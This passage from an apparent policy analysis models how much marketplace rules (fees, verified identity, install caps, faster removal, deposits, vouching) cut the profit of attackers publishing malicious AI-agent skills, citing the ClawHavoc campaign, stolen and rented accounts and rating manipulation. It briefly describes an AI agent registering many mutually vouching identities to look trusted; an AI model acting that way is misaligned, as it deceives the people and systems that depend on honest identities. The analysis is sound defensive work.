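- **Fee:** Each account costs $25 to open, as on Google Play, on top of the original $1.
- **Verified identity:** The attacker has to buy a verified account for $100, a middling price for a Google Play developer account on the dark web.
- **Cap on new accounts:** A new account can submit five skills, and each can have at most 50 installs.
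- **Faster removal:** Malicious skills stay up for four hours on average instead of four days.
- **Campaign removal:** The marketplace compares every skill with those it has blocked and removes the matches. This catches 80% of the attacker's skills that passed review, before anyone installs them.

The 80% figure is close to the share of heavily rewritten copies that Zhu's team detected in its first test, but it is probably too high against an attacker who knows about the comparison.

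The table shows the attacker's expected gain per attempt, first with the original numbers and then with one of them changed.

| Rule | Original numbers | Variants cost 1 cent | One attempt in 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | +$4.20 | +$4.69 | +$47.40 |
| Fee | +$1.70 | +$2.19 | +$44.90 |
| Verified identity | −$5.70 | −$5.21 | +$37.50 |
| Cap on new accounts | −$0.20 | +$0.29 | +$4.30 |
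| Faster removal | −$0.40 | +$0.09 | +$1.40 |
| Campaign removal | +$0.36 | +$0.85 | +$9.00 |

With the original numbers, verified identity clearly makes the attack unprofitable, while the cap and faster removal only just do.

The results for the fee and verified identity depend on how quickly the marketplace bans accounts. If it banned an account after one blocked skill, the $25 fee would exceed the attacker's earnings per attempt by $21.70. The attacker makes money once an account lasts for seven attempts with the fee, or 24 with verified identity. Banning at the first alarm would also ban many honest authors, because scanners raise so many false alarms. OpenClaw can already hide a publisher's later uploads until somebody reviews them, which would limit attempts per account without a ban.

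Verified identity is the only rule that clearly still works when variants become cheaper to write. Attackers used to pay for variants. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of a criminal forum, reports that sellers charge from a few dollars to disguise one malicious program so that antivirus products miss it. At $5 a variant, the hypothetical attacker would lose 30 cents per attempt without any new rule. A language model can reword a skill for about a cent. At that price, the cap and faster removal no longer make the attack unprofitable.

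No single rule is enough if one attempt in 10 passes. An attacker then needs only 29 attempts for a 95% chance that at least one passes. No single rule is enough if an install is worth $3 instead of $1 either, because the attacker then at least breaks even under every rule.

Combining rules works much better. Suppose the marketplace faces the worst case, where one attempt in 10 passes and each variant costs a cent. If it removes skills within four hours and recognises 80% of the variants, the attacker's expected income per attempt falls from $48 to 40 cents. The account fee raises the cost of accounts to $2.60 per attempt, so the attacker can expect to lose $2.21 each time. Rules that reduce the attacker's income multiply each other's effect, and a fee per account sets a minimum cost even when variants cost almost nothing to write.

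The four-hour average must count the whole time each skill is available, including skills that staff find late, whereas PyPI's response times count only from the report. If 19 in 20 skills come down in four hours and the other stays up for 60 days, the average is about 76 hours. At that average, the attacker makes nearly $5 per attempt even with all three rules in force, instead of losing $2.21.

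The model leaves out costs that don't depend on the number of attempts, such as renting the malware. The Mac infostealer behind ClawHavoc rents for $500 to $1,000 a month. Over 300 attempts, the invented attacker makes $510 under the fee and $108 under campaign removal, so the rent could turn either profit into a loss. The rent would matter less to attackers who also use the malware elsewhere.

### What a fee costs honest authors

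Someone who publishes one free skill pays the full $25 account fee for it, while the attacker spreads the fee over ten attempts. If one attempt in ten passes, the fee would have to reach $475 before the attacker stopped making money, and hardly any hobbyists would pay that to publish a free skill.

Friedman and Resnick foresaw this problem in an example where money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones. A fee has to be at least 111 units to stop a rich player from cheating and coming back, but a poor player can expect to gain at most 10 units from taking part. Any fee high enough to deter the rich players therefore drives out the poor ones.

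Their preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier." An intermediary checks each person's real identity, then signs one pseudonym for that person without seeing it. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. The person can show that the pseudonym is genuine, but not even the intermediary knows whose it is. A banned publisher can't get another one, and a dissident who writes privacy tools doesn't have to reveal a name to the marketplace.

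How much a ban sets a publisher back also depends on how many marketplaces share the system. If ClawHub and skills.sh counted as one "arena", in Friedman and Resnick's term, a publisher banned from one couldn't start again on the other. But anyone could then connect everything a person published on both.

### Limits on new accounts

In the model, the cap works mostly by limiting installs. If the marketplace allowed only five submissions per account but didn't limit installs, the attacker's gain would fall by just 10 cents, to $4.10. Another user-written guide on ClawHub says the site may limit publishers to five new skills an hour. At that rate, hightower6eu would have needed about three days, instead of one, to upload the 354 skills it published on 31 January. The delay would have given staff time to react, but an attacker could avoid it by using several accounts.

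Limiting installs to 50 would hurt honest newcomers whose skills people want. Friedman and Resnick found that starting newcomers on small stakes is less efficient than having them pay dues to established players, because nobody receives what the newcomers lose. Raising the cap after a few clean weeks would reduce this harm. The cap should probably cover all of a publisher's skills together, or an attacker could publish several copies and get 50 installs from each.

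A rival could also use bots to fill an honest newcomer's 50 allowed installs and shut out real users. Counting only installs by signed-in users would make this harder. Only a marketplace that controls downloads can enforce a cap, so indexes such as skills.sh cannot.

The cap also gives attackers a reason to use older accounts. On the freelance site Fiverr, nevilfx offers an old Google Play account to developers who want to avoid the store's 14-day test for newcomers (*I will provide old google play console for weekly rent and transfer*). A rule for new accounts can therefore create a rental market for old ones, though one advert doesn't show how common this is.

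### Attackers who avoid these costs

Someone who steals an account avoids the fee, the document check and the cap on newcomers. The Shai-Hulud worm on npm took over more accounts automatically as it spread. A stolen account may also reach far more people than a new one. If its skills get 1,000 installs an hour and are removed after four hours, the hypothetical attacker still makes an expected $40 per attempt, before costs. Against stolen accounts, a waiting period in the installer, like pnpm's, works better than any rule for publishers, because it applies no matter who controls the account.

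Attackers can also buy a publisher account that already has a track record. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 social media accounts for sale on one trading site, with a combined asking price of $366.7 million. The 1,590 sales with a known price totalled $1.16 million, or about $730 each, so sale prices are probably far below asking prices. There seems to be no comparable count for skill publisher accounts.

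Identity checks don't rule out borrowed identities either. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs, but DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language shop that sells TikTok accounts advertised as already identity-verified. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports four offers to pay someone to act as an identity proxy, at a median of $60 an hour, on a site where AI agents hire people for tasks. Four offers are too few to establish a market price. If an hour were enough to open an account, the attacker would lose $1.70 per attempt and make money again once each account lasted for 14 attempts.

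Some attackers aren't trying to make a profit. The University of Cambridge team tracked fake-account prices before 61 national elections and found that they rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, which the team attributes to demand from influence campaigns. A government that wants to spy on a few developers doesn't need to earn back what it spends. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Those attempts cost $180 with no new rule and $3,150 with verified identity, and few governments would be put off by the higher amount.

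For such attackers, the numbers of attempts and victims matter more than profit. If campaign removal catches 80% of the skills that pass review, the chance of success in 300 attempts falls from 95% to 45%, and getting back to 95% takes about 1,500 attempts. Faster removal doesn't change the chance of success, but it cuts installs per success from 480 to 20, which helps less if the attacker's intended target is among the people who installed the skill.

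### Deposits

A deposit works like a fee that honest publishers get back. Suppose a new publisher leaves $100 with the marketplace and loses it if staff confirm that one of their skills is malicious. For the hypothetical attacker, this has almost the same effect as a $100 verified account. With the original numbers and ten attempts per account, the attacker loses $5.80 per attempt. An honest publisher gives up only the interest on $100, which is $5 a year at 5%.

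Friedman and Resnick mention such bonds only in a footnote. They object that somebody has to decide who has misbehaved, and that people on the internet often distrust central authorities. A skill marketplace already makes such decisions when it bans publishers, but with deposits, a wrong decision would also take the publisher's money. Microsoft, for example, could restore a theme it had wrongly called malicious. With deposits, it would also have had to return the developer's money. A marketplace that kept the deposits of banned publishers would have a financial reason to reject appeals. Giving the money to a charity would remove that reason.

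The marketplace also has to decide when to return the deposit. If it does so after 30 days, an attacker can publish a harmless skill, collect the money and then add malware in an update. It would be safer to hold the deposit as long as the publisher can release updates. But if an attacker steals a publisher's account, the deposit belongs to the victim, so the risk of losing it doesn't deter the thief.

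No trial shows how well deposits would work for skills. The closest attempt is ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains. It includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, with an option for checkers to put up money they can lose. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that by 13 May nobody had put that registry into use on the three blockchains they studied.

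The ratings part of ERC-8004 was in use, and manipulating it could cost almost nothing. On the cheapest of the three blockchains, the median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 out of 100 was about a quarter of a cent, because a single fake rating was usually enough. Owners aren't allowed to rate their own agents, but they can get around this by using a new account. Xiong and colleagues traced which accounts had received their first money from the same source, and concluded that 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, were part of coordinated groups. They recommend making a rating more expensive as its influence grows, for example by requiring a deposit that the reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes the rating.

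*Anduin* (2026) proposes basing ratings only on payments that agents have settled, so that faking popularity costs money. This would be hard to apply to free skills because they involve no payments.

### Vouching

A marketplace could instead ask established publishers to vouch for newcomers. This costs honest authors no money, but Douceur proved that an attacker who controls enough accepted accounts can use them to vouch for any number of new ones. If a newcomer needs three accounts to vouch for it, the attacker needs only three, and each new account can vouch for more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one AI agent registers many identities that vouch for one another until it looks like a widely trusted business partner. It proposes tying every identity to a verified person, which brings back the costs of identity checks.

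On 21 January 2026, arXiv, the site where scientists post papers before peer review, started requiring first-time posters to get an endorsement from an established author in the same field. Before that, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that arXiv wanted to reduce a growing number of fraudulent submissions. The Next Web later reported that arXiv would also ban researchers for a year if they submitted papers they hadn't read, so endorsement alone apparently wasn't enough. The two rules support each other, since a banned author who registers under a new name needs a new endorsement.

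The other trial is Vouch, a tool that the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February for open-source projects flooded with worthless AI-written code. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, explains that contributors must be vouched for, and that a project can "denounce" the worst offenders, which blocks them. Each project sets its own criteria. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, projects can also combine their lists so that newcomers don't have to prove themselves everywhere. But one careless project can then let an attacker into all the others.

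There are no published figures on whether abuse fell in either trial. In both, an established member judges something they understand, such as a paper in their own field. On a skill marketplace, a member vouching for a stranger would have to judge whether that person might add malware later.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the damage from a bad judgement. Participants form a network in which each link can carry a limited amount of trust, and newcomers receive trust only through those links. For skills, an established publisher might vouch for marta-dev up to 200 installs. If marta-dev then opened 50 more accounts and vouched for them all, the 51 accounts together could still reach only 200 installs. An attacker could get more only by persuading or compromising another established publisher.

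Vouching could raise a newcomer's install cap instead of deciding who may publish. An author who knows nobody could start with a cap of 50 installs and earn a higher one over time, while an author someone vouches for could start at 200. Whoever vouches would need something to lose, such as the right to vouch for others, or established publishers could sell their endorsements.
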